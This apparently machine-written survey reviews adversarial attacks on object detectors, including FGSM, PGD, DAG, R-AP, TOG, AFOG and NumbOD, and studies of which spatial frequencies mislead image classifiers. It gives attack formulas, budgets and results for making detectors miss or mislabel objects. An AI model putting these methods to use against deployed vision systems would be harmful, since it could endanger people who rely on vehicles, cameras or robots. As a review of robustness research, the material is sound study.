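# Spatial-frequency attacks on object detectors: combining pixel-domain and frequency-domain perturbations

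## Detectors, small image perturbations and spatial frequency

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and labels it. Cars, surveillance cameras and robots depend on such models. An attacker can make a detector fail by changing the pixels slightly in a carefully computed way. Image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label, have the same weakness. The detector may miss a pedestrian, mislabel a stop sign or put a box in the wrong place, while a person looking at the image notices nothing odd.

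A spatial-frequency attack computes a small change to an image. It aims both to corrupt the detector's boxes and labels and to control the change's spatial frequency, which is low for smooth variations in brightness and high for fine texture. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) describe *NumbOD* as the first attack of this kind to work across detector designs. The first aim comes from machine learning and the second from signal processing, so judging whether combining them helps requires some knowledge of both fields.

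### What a detector returns

For each image, a detector returns a list of entries, each with a class label, a score between 0 and 1, and four coordinates that define a bounding box. A street photograph might give "car, 0.93" with one box and "person, 0.71" with another. Some detectors also compute an objectness score, an estimate of whether a box contains an object of any class.

Detectors produce this list in different ways. The best-known two-stage design is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). A convolutional network first turns the image into a grid of features. A small network then slides over the grid and, at each position, uses nine reference rectangles ("anchors") in three sizes and three shapes. For each anchor, it outputs an objectness score and four numbers that shift and resize the rectangle. An image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has roughly 20,000 anchors, and removing near-duplicates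 leaves about 2,000 proposals. The second stage uses only the highest-scoring proposals. It pools the features under each one to a fixed size, then computes class scores and a refined box (*Rethinking Transformer-based Set Prediction for Object Detection*, 2020).

One-stage detectors skip the proposals. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the first YOLO detector, which lays a 7×7 grid over the image and predicts two boxes per cell, 98 in all. Training pushes each box's confidence value towards the probability that an object is present multiplied by the overlap between the predicted and true boxes. The final scores are the confidence multiplied by the cell's class probabilities. Later YOLO detectors predict far more boxes and have changed the values predicted for each one. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a dense output of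 8,400 candidates, each with four coordinates and one score per class, but no separate objectness value.

Dense prediction creates duplicates because several neighbouring candidates fit the same car about equally well. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them after the network has finished. It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. Redmon and colleagues reported that NMS added 2 to 3 points of accuracy to their detector and was more critical for older designs. According to Jocher and colleagues, most convolutional detectors still rely on it. NMS uses both scores and coordinates, so a perturbation can disrupt it by changing either. For example, if the boxes shrink until they no longer overlap, the duplicates survive.

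Transformer detectors remove the need for NMS through their training. A transformer is a network in which every position can draw on information from every other. In *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020) proposed DETR, a detector in which a fixed number of learned vectors ("object queries") each produce one box and one class, which can be "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one prediction, and the network is trained to output "no object" for all the others. A second box on the same car therefore counts as an error, and the network learns not to produce it. YOLO26 does not use a transformer, but its default output also needs no NMS and contains at most 300 detections. A dense output with NMS is available as an option.

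These designs have few internal parts in common for an attacker to target. A method that lowers objectness scores cannot work on the dense output of YOLO26, which has none, and a method that exploits NMS cannot work on DETR, which does not use it. The outputs common to all the designs are boxes and class scores.

### Overlap and average precision

Evaluating a detector requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as correct. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 100×100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 25 pixels too far to the right. They share 75×100 = 7,500 pixels and together cover 20,000 − 7,500 = 12,500, so the IoU is 0.60. The predicted box counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75.

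The same displacement reduces IoU more for small objects, as Redmon and colleagues noted. A shift of 5 pixels leaves a 100×100 box with an IoU of about 0.90, but a 20×20 box with only 300/500, or 0.60.

Average precision (AP) turns such verdicts into one number per class. Take a test set with two dogs in it, for which a detector returns three dog boxes. The box with score 0.9 fits the first dog closely, the box with score 0.8 lies on a bush, and the box with score 0.7 covers the second dog with an IoU of 0.60. Now go down the list by score and note the precision, the share of boxes so far that are right, each time a new dog turns up. At an IoU threshold of 0.5 it is 1/1 for the first dog and 2/3 for the second, which averages to 0.83. At a threshold of 0.75 the last box no longer counts, the second dog contributes zero, and AP falls to 0.50. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes.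 If cats have an AP of 0.50 at both thresholds, then mAP50 is 0.67 and mAP75 is 0.50. (Benchmarks interpolate the precision curve in slightly different ways, so software may disagree with a hand calculation in the second decimal.)

Real detectors show the same gap between the two thresholds. Zhou and colleagues measured an mAP50 of 50.98 and an mAP75 of 34.74, both out of 100, for Faster R-CNN on unperturbed images from MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with hand-drawn boxes.

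Detection scores affect mAP only through their order, so a perturbation that makes the detector report many low-scoring false objects can leave mAP nearly unchanged. If the bush box had scored 0.1, for example, the dog AP at 0.5 would have been 1. mAP also combines every kind of error, so a fall doesn't show whether the detector missed objects, misplaced them or mislabelled them. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) therefore score localization and classification separately in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*.

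### The perturbation, its budget and the attacker

An adversarial perturbation, written δ, is a small change added to an image x and computed to make a model err. The most common definition of "small" limits the largest change to any single pixel value. This is the L∞ bound, and its limit ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, every red, green and blue value may change by up to 8 in either direction, about 3% of the range. On a 0–1 scale, the same budget is 8/255.

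Within that limit the attacker looks for the δ that makes the model's loss as large as possible:

maximize L(x + δ, θ, y) over δ, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here θ is the model's parameters, y is the correct answer, and L is the loss, which measures how wrong the output is and which training reduces. A classifier's loss concerns one label, but a detector's typically has separate parts for class, box position and objectness, as Winter and colleagues set out, and the attacker may raise any or all of them. The detector can then miss a real object (vanishing), report one that is not there (fabrication), give a detected object the wrong class (mislabelling), misplace a box, or make several of these errors at once. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any error, whereas a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, such as classifying a stop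 sign as a speed limit sign.

How an attacker can compute δ depends on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can differentiate the loss directly. A black-box attacker lacks them, and must either query the model and observe its outputs or compute δ on a different model, called the surrogate, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target model. Winter and colleagues also recognize a grey-box case, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the trained parameters.

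Changes of 3% can matter because their effects add up across the inputs, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight of average size m and adds up the results. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by εmn. The limit on each pixel stays at ε however large the image is, but the change in the total grows with n. A colour image of 640×480 pixels has 921,600 values, so aligned changes move the total by 921,600εm. Random changes of ±ε mostly cancel, and with weights of equal size they would typically move the total by about εm√n, or 960εm.

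The sum is correct for a linear unit. It is less clear whether it explains the failures of deep networks, since it assumes that a network behaves linearly between an image and its perturbed version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, and one can find the pieces along the line from an image to its perturbed copy. The image and its copy lay in different pieces, and the adversarial direction crossed more pieces than a random direction did. The gradient at the clean image is therefore a usable but rough guide to how the network behaves eight grey levels away, which matters when choosing between a one-step and a multi-step attack.

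### One gradient step, or many

The method that Goodfellow and colleagues drew from their argument, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the image through the model and computes the loss against the correct answer. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel value. The attacker keeps only the sign of each derivative and moves every value by the full ε in that direction. With ε = 8, a value of 120 becomes 128 whether its derivative is +0.0001 or +0.03. A value of 252 would become 260, which is above the maximum of 255, so the attacker clips it to 255. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of an early code library for such attacks, lists this clipping as an option.

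Goodfellow and colleagues raised one network's error rate on handwritten digits to 89.4% this way. But they let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a 0–1 scale, about eight times the 8/255 limit common for photographs.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the leap with short steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts from the image plus a random perturbation inside the budget, and then repeats

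xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, pulls any value that has strayed more than ε from the original back to the limit. Let ε be 8 and α be 2, and let one pixel value start at its original level. Four steps upwards use up its budget, and a fifth has no effect. But the attacker computes a new gradient at every step, so if the sign flips at step six, the value can come down again. FGSM has no such chance to correct itself. Mądry and colleagues in fact found successful perturbations that pointed *against* the gradient at the clean image.

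They also tested whether PGD gets stuck in poor solutions. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of a handful of images. The final losses for each image were close together, so they conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better. This evidence comes from small classifiers and may not hold for detectors, whose loss has several terms with gradients that can push δ in different directions.

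Taking many steps instead of one does make attacks on detectors more effective. Zhou and colleagues found that, at ε = 8 on MS-COCO, FGSM cut the mAP50 of Faster R-CNN from 50.98 to 17.81, while PGD cut it to 3.96. Both methods were baselines in a paper promoting a rival attack, so the results probably don't overstate PGD's strength. Zhou and colleagues ran neither method on one-stage detectors, arguing that attacks designed for classification do not apply directly to them. The obstacle is mainly the loss, since the update rule needs only a loss and its gradient, and an attacker can supply both for any detector trained by gradient descent.

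These are all white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the model's parameters. Attacks are considerably less effective without that access. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained on perturbed images kept 46% accuracy against white-box PGD and more than 64% against black-box transfer attacks.

### Spatial frequency and three transforms

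Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Clear sky is nearly all low frequency, while grass, hair and the rim of a road sign contribute high frequencies.

The two-dimensional Fourier transform represents an image as a sum of waves, each with its own direction, wavelength, strength and offset, and the inverse transform recovers the pixels exactly. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) used the transform to build low-pass and high-pass filters. The low-pass filter sets every wave outside a chosen square of low frequencies to zero and transforms back, and the high-pass filter does the same with a square around the highest frequencies. They also added waves of a fixed strength to test images, one at a time, to map which waves raise a classifier's error rate. In their measurements, natural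 images concentrate in the low frequencies, while random pixel noise spreads evenly over all frequencies. A faint perturbation can therefore be negligible compared with the image at low frequencies but similar in strength to it at high ones.

The discrete cosine transform also splits an image into spatial frequencies, but it uses only cosine waves, so every coefficient is a real number. JPEG compression applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels and rounds the high-frequency coefficients coarsely, so compression alone can remove part of a perturbation.

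A Fourier wave runs across the whole image, so its coefficient doesn't show where an edge lies. Wavelets are short patterns, so their coefficients keep a rough location. The discrete wavelet transform (DWT), which NumbOD uses, applies a smoothing filter and a differencing filter along the rows and columns. The four combinations give four subbands, each half the width and height of the image: LL (smoothed in both directions), LH and HL (smoothed in one direction and differenced in the other) and HH (differenced in both directions).

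The simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, needs only a block of 2×2 pixels. Call the upper pixels a and b and the lower ones c and d. Then

LL = (a + b + c + d)/2
LH = (a − b + c − d)/2
HL = (a + b − c − d)/2
HH = (a − b − c + d)/2

Here are three perturbations of such a block, with the pixels in the order a, b, c, d:

| Change to the pixels | LL | LH | HL | HH | Block average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
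| +8, +8, +8, +8 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| +8, −8, −8, +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| +8, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | +2 |

The uniform block lies wholly in LL and the checkerboard wholly in HH. Both use the full budget of 8 on every pixel, so their squared changes add up to the same total. If a later step averages the block to a single pixel, it preserves the uniform change but removes the checkerboard. Detectors commonly resize their inputs. The first YOLO, for example, resizes every image to 448×448. If the resizing averaged 2×2 blocks, a checkerboard in an 896×896 photograph would be gone before the first layer.

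More generally, as the last row illustrates, the four pixel values and the four coefficients are two descriptions of the same perturbation, and either set can be computed from the other. A change to one pixel spreads over all four subbands, and a change to one HH coefficient spreads over all four pixels. Every pixel attack therefore has frequency content, even if its designer did not consider it, and every frequency attack ultimately changes pixels.

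### What "frequency-domain attack" can mean

If the two descriptions are equivalent, "frequency-domain" must refer to something other than the perturbation itself. Papers use the term for three different things.

A frequency-domain attack can mean one in which δ may contain only certain frequencies. Yin and colleagues restricted random noise this way by drawing it pixel by pixel, filtering it to a band, and rescaling it to a fixed overall strength. An attacker can filter the output of PGD in the same manner, but filtering can push a perturbation that was within the budget over it. For example, the change +8, +8, +8, −8 is within a budget of 8 and has coefficients LL = LH = HL = 8 and HH = −8. If HH is removed and the rest is transformed back, the first pixel changes by 12. Clipping that change to 8 reintroduces some of the frequencies that the filter removed. If a restricted attack succeeds,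 the permitted band is enough to fool the model, but the other bands may also be harmful.

"Frequency-domain" can also describe the space an attacker searches, where the attacker adjusts some or all of the coefficients instead of the pixels and then converts the result to an image. If every coefficient is free, this search can reach exactly the same perturbations as a pixel search, so its success is not evidence about any particular band. The two searches may still follow different paths. Suppose the gradient over a 2×2 block of pixels is 3, 1, 1, 1. A sign step on the pixels raises all four equally, which changes only the LL coefficient. The same gradient in Haar coefficients is also 3, 1, 1, 1, but a sign step on the coefficients raises all four equally, which changes only the first pixel.

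Frequency can also enter an attack through a loss term. The attacker still adjusts pixels and can change any frequency band, but the objective includes a quantity that depends on the frequency content of δ. NumbOD combines a spatial term, which acts on boxes and labels, with a frequency term that favours change in HH and penalizes change in LL. The spatial term can outweigh the frequency term, so only measuring the finished perturbation shows how much of it is in HH. Determining whether the frequency term helped the attack requires a run without it.

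## Pixel attacks written for detectors, 2017 to 2025

PGD succeeds against a classifier once a single label is wrong. For a street photograph with five cars, a detector should output five labels and five boxes, and one perturbation has to spoil all of them. The detector also scores thousands of candidate boxes per image, and several usually fit the same car. If the attacker lowers only the best box's score, NMS keeps a neighbouring box instead, and the detector still reports the car.

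Detectors also drop low-scoring candidates during post-processing, so mislabeling a box that the detector would have dropped anyway doesn't change the output. The early attacks on detectors therefore work on the candidates before any filtering.

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, overstated the case when they inferred from such differences that attack techniques for classifiers are "not applicable" to detectors. Their own attack, TOG, takes the same steps as PGD, a classifier attack, but with a different loss.

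### Three losses and the failures they cause

In a slightly shortened form of the notation that Winter and colleagues use, the three parts of a detector's loss are:

L_obj = −Σ [ yᵢ log ôᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − ôᵢ) ], over all candidate boxes
L_loc = Σ SmoothL1(bᵢ − b̂ᵢ), over the candidates matched to true objects
L_cls = −Σ log p̂ᵢ(true class), over the same matched candidates

In the objectness loss, yᵢ is 1 if candidate i contains an object and 0 if it does not, and ôᵢ is the detector's estimate. If an attacker lowers ô from 0.9 to 0.1 for a box on a car, the box's contribution to the loss rises from 0.11 to 2.30, and the detector misses the car. On an empty road, where y is 0, the loss rises by the same amount when ô increases from 0.1 to 0.9, and the detector reports an object that isn't there. Maximizing L_obj therefore produces both types of error. To produce only one, the attacker has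 to replace the true label y with a false one.

Raising the localization loss misplaces boxes. The loss applies SmoothL1 to the differences between b and b̂, the true and predicted centre, width and height. SmoothL1(z) is z²/2 when |z| is below 1 and |z| − ½ otherwise. Its slope never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so the gradient stops growing once a box is far off. A box whose IoU falls below the threshold lowers mAP both by leaving an object undetected and by counting as a false detection.

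Raising the classification loss makes the detector mislabel objects. In detectors without an objectness score, attackers also make objects vanish this way, by raising the score of the "no object" class or lowering the scores of all the real classes.

### DAG and R-AP, two attacks on region proposals

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated detection as many classification problems in one image. Their algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), works on the region proposals of Faster R-CNN. It assigns each proposal a wrong class at random and then minimizes

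L = Σ [ score of the correct class − score of the assigned wrong class ]

over the proposals. At every step, the algorithm adds up the gradients of those proposals that the detector still classifies correctly, rescales the sum so that the largest pixel change is 0.5, and applies it to the image. It stops when no correctly classified proposal is left, or after 150 steps.

A perturbed image produces new proposals, which the detector may classify correctly. Xie and colleagues dealt with this by raising the IoU threshold for NMS inside the proposal stage from 0.7 to 0.9, which increased the number of proposals from around 300 to around 3,000 per image. Most boxes that could contain an object then lay within a few pixels of one that the attack had already targeted. The attack grew stronger as the threshold rose.

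DAG reduced the mAP of a Faster R-CNN with the VGG-16 backbone (the network that extracts image features) from 69.14 to 5.92 on the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, an older dataset with 20 object classes. Shuffling the rows and columns of the same perturbations left mAP at 68.68, so the damage came from their spatial pattern, not their size. DAG sets no fixed limit on how much a pixel can change. In principle, 150 steps of 0.5 could move a pixel by 75 grey levels, although the largest change in the paper's main example is below 10.

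DAG attacks class labels but not box positions. As published, it cannot run on YOLO or DETR because it needs a proposal stage. Its perturbations transferred poorly even between versions of Faster R-CNN. Those computed with a ZFNet backbone lowered the VGG-16 detector's score only from 69.14 to 66.01.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, attacked an earlier stage of the detector, the region proposal network. Many detectors of the time shared a few standard proposal networks, so an attacker could damage a detector by disabling its proposal network, without knowing its later stages. Their attack, R-AP, sums two losses. The label loss, Σ log sⱼ, lowers the objectness score s of each good proposal, and the shape loss pushes the four predicted offsets of its box towards very large values.

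The direction of each step probably depends mostly on the shape loss. Li and colleagues added the two losses without weights and scaled each step to a fixed length. They set the target offsets to 100,000, so the derivative of each squared error has a magnitude of about 200,000, whereas the derivative of log s is below 2.5 for every proposal the attack counts (those with s above 0.4).

R-AP also limits the perturbation differently, by requiring the peak signal-to-noise ratio to stay above 30 dB. On the 0–255 scale, this allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 in brightness. This limit is looser than the usual L∞ budget of 8, because it allows every perturbation within that budget as well as many with much larger changes at single pixels.

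On 3,000 validation images from MS-COCO 2014, R-AP cut the mAP50 of the VGG-16 Faster R-CNN from 59.2 to 5.1, while random noise lowered it only to 58.7. R-AP was less effective against deeper backbones, and with ResNet-152 mAP50 fell from 64.8 to 17.3. Li and colleagues used R-FCN, another proposal-based detector, as the black-box target. The best single perturbation lowered its mAP50 from 60.1 to 52.0, and a scaled sum of perturbations from five proposal networks lowered it to 47.0. R-AP attacks the proposal network, which one-stage detectors lack.

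These results, and the others from before 2025 in this section, show how the methods developed, but the detectors involved are several generations old.

### TOG: a separate objective for each failure

Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, described their attack as training in reverse. Training keeps the images fixed and changes the model's parameters, while TOG (Targeted adversarial Objectness Gradient) keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image. The attacker writes down a false answer O* and moves the image towards it:

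xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, O*)) )

For vanishing, the target output O* is the empty set, so the attack alters the image to make the detector find no objects. For mislabelling, O* keeps the detected boxes but gives each one a wrong class, either the detector's second most likely class or its least likely. For fabrication, the attack pushes the detector's output away from the original rather than towards a specific false one.

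Chow and colleagues published two versions of these objectives. For vanishing, the *TOG* report of April 2020 uses the full detector loss, while the comparison paper of July 2020 uses only the objectness loss. For YOLOv3, these two vanishing losses are the same because no candidate is matched to an object when the target contains none. The localization and classification sums are then empty, and only the penalty on high objectness remains.

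The two versions use different objectives for fabrication. The July version raises objectness everywhere, while the April version raises the whole loss against the original detections, which suppresses the real objects as well as creating false ones. The April objective is almost exactly the July paper's untargeted attack.

With a perturbation budget of 0.031 on a 0–1 scale (8/255) and ten steps, the April attacks reduced YOLOv3's mAP on PASCAL VOC from 83.43 to 0.31 for vanishing and 1.41 for fabrication. Mislabelling reduced it to 4.58 when the target was the second-choice class and 1.73 when it was the least likely class. On MS-COCO, the vanishing attack reduced YOLOv3's mAP from 54.89 to 0.51. On VOC, it reduced the mAP of SSD300, another one-stage detector, from 78.09 to 5.58.

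The near-zero values look alike although the outputs are quite different, so Chow and colleagues added a separate success rate for each goal. For vanishing, they count the share of original detections that no box in the new output covers. The fabrication criterion is easy to meet, since one additional box anywhere in the image counts as a success.

TOG needs no proposal network, so Chow and colleagues could compare it with DAG and R-AP on a detector that has one. They ran all three on the same Faster R-CNN and VOC images, with a clean mAP of 67.37:

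| Attack | mAP | Largest pixel change (0–255) | Pixels changed | Seconds per image | mAP after resizing from 600×600 to 500×500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 8 | 98% | 1.7 | 15.07 |
| DAG | 3.56 | 6 | 49% | 8.0 | 46.58 |
| R-AP | 4.78 | 21 | 53% | 4.0 | 56.96 |

TOG produces the lowest mAP, but DAG comes within one point of it while changing half as many pixels and with a smaller maximum change. TOG's main advantages are its speed and the range of detectors it can attack.

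The last column is relevant to frequency. None of the three attacks controls the frequency content of δ, and a modest reduction in image size undid most of the damage from DAG and R-AP. Chow and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail, which can't be the whole explanation because enlarging the images to 700×700 also brought the detector back to 30.96 under DAG and 53.21 under R-AP. The attacks' effectiveness probably also depends on how the perturbations line up with the detector's grid of features.

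Researchers disagree about how general TOG is. Chow and colleagues say it does not depend on special structures. Zhou and colleagues object that it relies on region proposals or anchors and so cannot attack Sparse R-CNN, which uses learned proposals instead. Their objection is fair for the published formulas, although the same steps would work with another loss.

### From object regions to learned attention

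LGP, a 2024 attack, concentrates its perturbation on image regions that contain objects. Zhou and colleagues report that it works on detectors of various designs and does not limit the perturbation by an L∞ or similar norm. In their tests on MS-COCO, it reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP50 to 1.49, while PGD reduced it to 3.96.

LGP's lower score came with a more visible change. LGP scored 0.52 on IW-SSIM, a structural measure of distortion where lower is better, while PGD scored 0.18. On VFNet, a one-stage detector, LGP reduced mAP50 to 13.49, and TOG did slightly better by reducing it to 12.85. These figures come from a paper proposing a competing attack, but they are little evidence that concentrating on objects helps by itself.

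Zhou and colleagues also criticize LGP for leaving boxes on the main objects while changing their labels. They base this criticism on example images, and mAP50 can't test it because that metric combines box errors and label errors in one score.

In 2025, Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented AFOG, which learns where to perturb. Despite the name, its attention map is not the attention inside a transformer. It is a set of weights, one per pixel value, that belongs to the attack:

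x_adv = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

P is the perturbation, A is the attention map, and ⊙ multiplies them value by value. A starts at 1 everywhere, and P starts as random noise within the budget. At each of ten steps, the attacker computes a loss that combines boxes and class labels, then updates P using the sign of the loss gradient and A using the normalized gradient. The map can weaken a change freely but strengthen it only up to the budget. For example, with a budget of 8 and a P of 6, an A of 0.5 gives a change of 3, while an A of 1.5 gives 9, which the projection cuts to 8.

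AFOG uses only boxes and class scores, so it applies to both transformer and convolutional detectors, but it needs gradients and therefore white-box access. With a budget of 0.031, it reduced the mAP of DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone from 42.1 to 4.1 on MS-COCO 2017, and that of a detector built on the Swin-L transformer from 56.8 to 7.3. Two of the twelve transformer detectors retained a larger share of their mAP, with DETA falling from 62.9 to 25.6 and AlignDETR from 51.4 to 18.1.

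A vanishing version, AFOG-V, replaces the detector's original output with an empty set, as TOG does, and reduced those two detectors to 3.7 and 1.6. Evidently they resisted the standard attack but not perturbations in general, and the choice of false output affected the results more than the choice of detector did.

Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG beats the next strongest attack on Swin by 82.7%. That percentage compares 7.3 for AFOG, computed with full access to the target, with 42.3 for an attack computed on a surrogate model and transferred. Most of the difference may come from AFOG's access to the target. DAG and R-AP were also transferred in this comparison because they cannot run directly on DETR or Swin.

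The comparison on older detectors is fairer, although Yahn and colleagues took the rival figures from earlier papers. On these detectors, AFOG performs about as well as TOG. It is better on SSD300 (0.50 against 0.86), slightly better on Faster R-CNN (2.38 or 2.07 against 2.64), and worse on YOLOv3 (2.28 or 2.62 against 0.56). The paper reports two different AFOG results for each of the last two detectors.

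The learned map accounts for a modest part of the effect. Removing it weakened the attack by 15.1% on average and by 30.6% at most, but these are relative differences between low scores. When AFOG reduces a detector's mAP to 7, a 15% difference is about one point.

### What the 2024 work set out to fix

When Zhou and colleagues designed NumbOD in 2024, they identified two problems with existing attacks. The first was that the attacks depended on one module of the detector, so a new detector design could make them ineffective. Zhou and colleagues therefore attacked only boxes and class scores. AFOG later did the same, and its results on twelve transformers suggest that this problem can be solved, at least when the attacker has access to gradients.

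The second problem was effort spent on the background. Zhou and colleagues argued that perturbing areas without objects often adds nothing and makes the attack less efficient. An attacker can save computation by leaving background *candidates* out of the loss, as DAG already did in 2017. But leaving background *pixels* unchanged may weaken the attack, because a detector's features at an object also depend on the pixels around it.

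The evidence from AFOG is mixed on this point. Its maps began on the main objects and then spread outwards, in one case to the sky above a boat, and the final perturbations changed about 97% of the pixels. But in two failed attacks that Yahn and colleagues examined, the map had missed the main object (a fire hydrant in one case), and the detector still found it. The objects clearly matter, but perturbing their surroundings may also help the attack.

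Zhou and colleagues used spatial frequency to guide the perturbation instead of masking out the background. They assumed that networks recognize objects largely by texture, so high-frequency changes would do the most harm where the objects are.

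## Which frequencies mislead image classifiers, 2018 to 2022

Researchers had been arguing for six years about whether high-frequency changes do the most harm when Zhou and colleagues assumed that they do. Most of them experimented on image classifiers, which are easier to test because each image has a single answer. Their results seem to conflict partly because they used different datasets and partly because they asked different questions. One experiment measures which frequencies disturb a network most, while another measures how quickly an attacker finds any perturbation that works, and the most effective frequencies may differ between the two.

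### One wave at a time

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) started from the mathematics of convolution in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights, the kernel, over the whole image. If a Fourier wave goes in, the same wave comes out stronger or weaker and possibly shifted. A stack of layers therefore multiplies the strength of each wave by one factor per layer. Suppose each of ten layers multiplies the strength of one wave by 1.5 and another by 0.9. The first comes out about 58 times as strong as it went in, and the second about a third as strong. So among all perturbations of the same overall size, a single wave disturbs the final features most.

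The proof holds for linear layers that treat the image as if its edges wrapped around. If some layers also shrink the feature grid, the worst perturbation is a mixture of a few waves. Real networks have nonlinear steps between the layers, so the proof gives a reason to expect this sensitivity in them but doesn't establish it.

Tsuzuku and Sato devised the single Fourier attack, which adds a wave of one frequency to every colour channel of an image and clips the result to valid pixel values. To choose the frequency, the attacker tries each one on a small batch of images and keeps the one that changes the most predictions, then uses that wave on every image. Two whole numbers specify the frequency, so the attacker searches over those instead of some 150,000 pixel values, and needs only the predicted labels.

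On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10/255, the best wave changed between 50.7% and 82.3% of the predictions of four convolutional networks. Random noise within the same budget changed 5.0% to 8.1%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a single wave used on four networks changed 34.6% to 49.7% of their predictions, while noise changed 8.2% to 11.5%. Changing a single pixel by the full range almost never had an effect. A network without convolutions mostly resisted the waves, which supports the explanation that convolution makes networks sensitive to them.

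On ImageNet, mid-frequency waves were the most harmful, and the networks were fairly robust to the highest frequencies. On the smaller datasets, the networks were sensitive to different frequencies, which also varied from one network to another. Tsuzuku and Sato concluded that adversarial perturbations are not necessarily high-frequency and advised researchers to test defences in a variety of settings.

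### Searching only the low frequencies

Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) suspected in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that black-box attackers who query the target model waste most of their queries on useless directions, and that useful directions are more common at low frequencies.

Researchers first added random noise of equal strength to 1,000 ImageNet images, drawing it either from all coefficients of the discrete cosine transform or only from the lowest-frequency ones. Noise from the full spectrum changed the fewest predictions. Keeping the lowest eighth of the frequencies along each axis gave the best results, with 2,352 adjustable numbers instead of 150,528.

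They then restricted the boundary attack, which needs only the predicted label, to low frequencies. The attack starts from a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, keeping each step only if the model still misclassifies the image. In the low-frequency version, the part of the spectrum kept was set separately for each image, from the lowest quarter along each axis down to the lowest 1/32, and the median number of queries fell from 4,020 to 1,128. A second attack, NES, estimates the gradient from the model's loss at random nearby points. Restricting it to the lowest half of the frequencies along each axis reduced its median from 22,389 queries to 12,444.

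The first of these savings is probably smaller than it looks. The original boundary attack makes two queries per step, but Guo and colleagues' version makes only one because it fixes the size of the random step. The median number of steps fell from about 2,010 to 1,128, a reduction by a factor of 1.8. NES improved by the same factor.

Low-frequency perturbations are faster to find, but not necessarily more damaging for their size. Guo and colleagues' white-box attack succeeded on every image with or without the restriction to low frequencies, but the restricted perturbations had a mean squared error of 6.94 × 10⁻⁵, against 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ for the unrestricted ones. An attacker who knows the gradient can thus find smaller perturbations by using the whole spectrum. When the attack used only the lowest 1/32 of the frequencies along each axis, its success rate dropped to 56%.

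Restricting the attack to low frequencies made the most difference against defences. Guo and colleagues defended the classifier by compressing its input images as JPEGs or reducing them to 3 bits per colour value. The ordinary boundary attack made no progress against these defences in 30,000 queries. The low-frequency version reduced its average error to about 0.001, the level they counted as success, without using any knowledge of the defence. *Guessing Smart* (2018) reported a similar gain in efficiency a few months later, using smooth random patterns called Perlin noise instead of cosine waves.

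### A smaller search, or a lower frequency?

Restricting an attack to low frequencies makes the perturbation smooth and leaves the attacker far fewer numbers to search. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) separated these two effects by comparing four masks that each kept the same number of frequency coefficients: the lowest, the highest, a middle band or a random selection. In the main comparison, each mask kept 128×128 of the 299×299 coefficients, or about 18%. If the smaller search explained the benefit of low-frequency attacks, all four masks should have helped about equally.

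Sharma and colleagues used a variant of PGD that adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, to each step. They ran it with a budget of 16/255 on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition on attacks and defences. They attacked an ordinary ImageNet classifier, an adversarially trained one, and the adversarially trained one with the preprocessing steps of the competition's four best defences in front of it. These steps were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations, and median smoothing.

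The low-frequency mask beat the other three masks throughout, so the smaller search was not the explanation. Whether it also beat the unrestricted attack depended on the target:

- On the ordinary classifier, the restriction weakened the white-box attack, and it did not improve transfer between ordinary classifiers.
- On the adversarially trained classifier, it helped when the attacker had only one step or had to produce a chosen wrong label. With ten steps and any wrong label allowed, the unrestricted attack already succeeded consistently.
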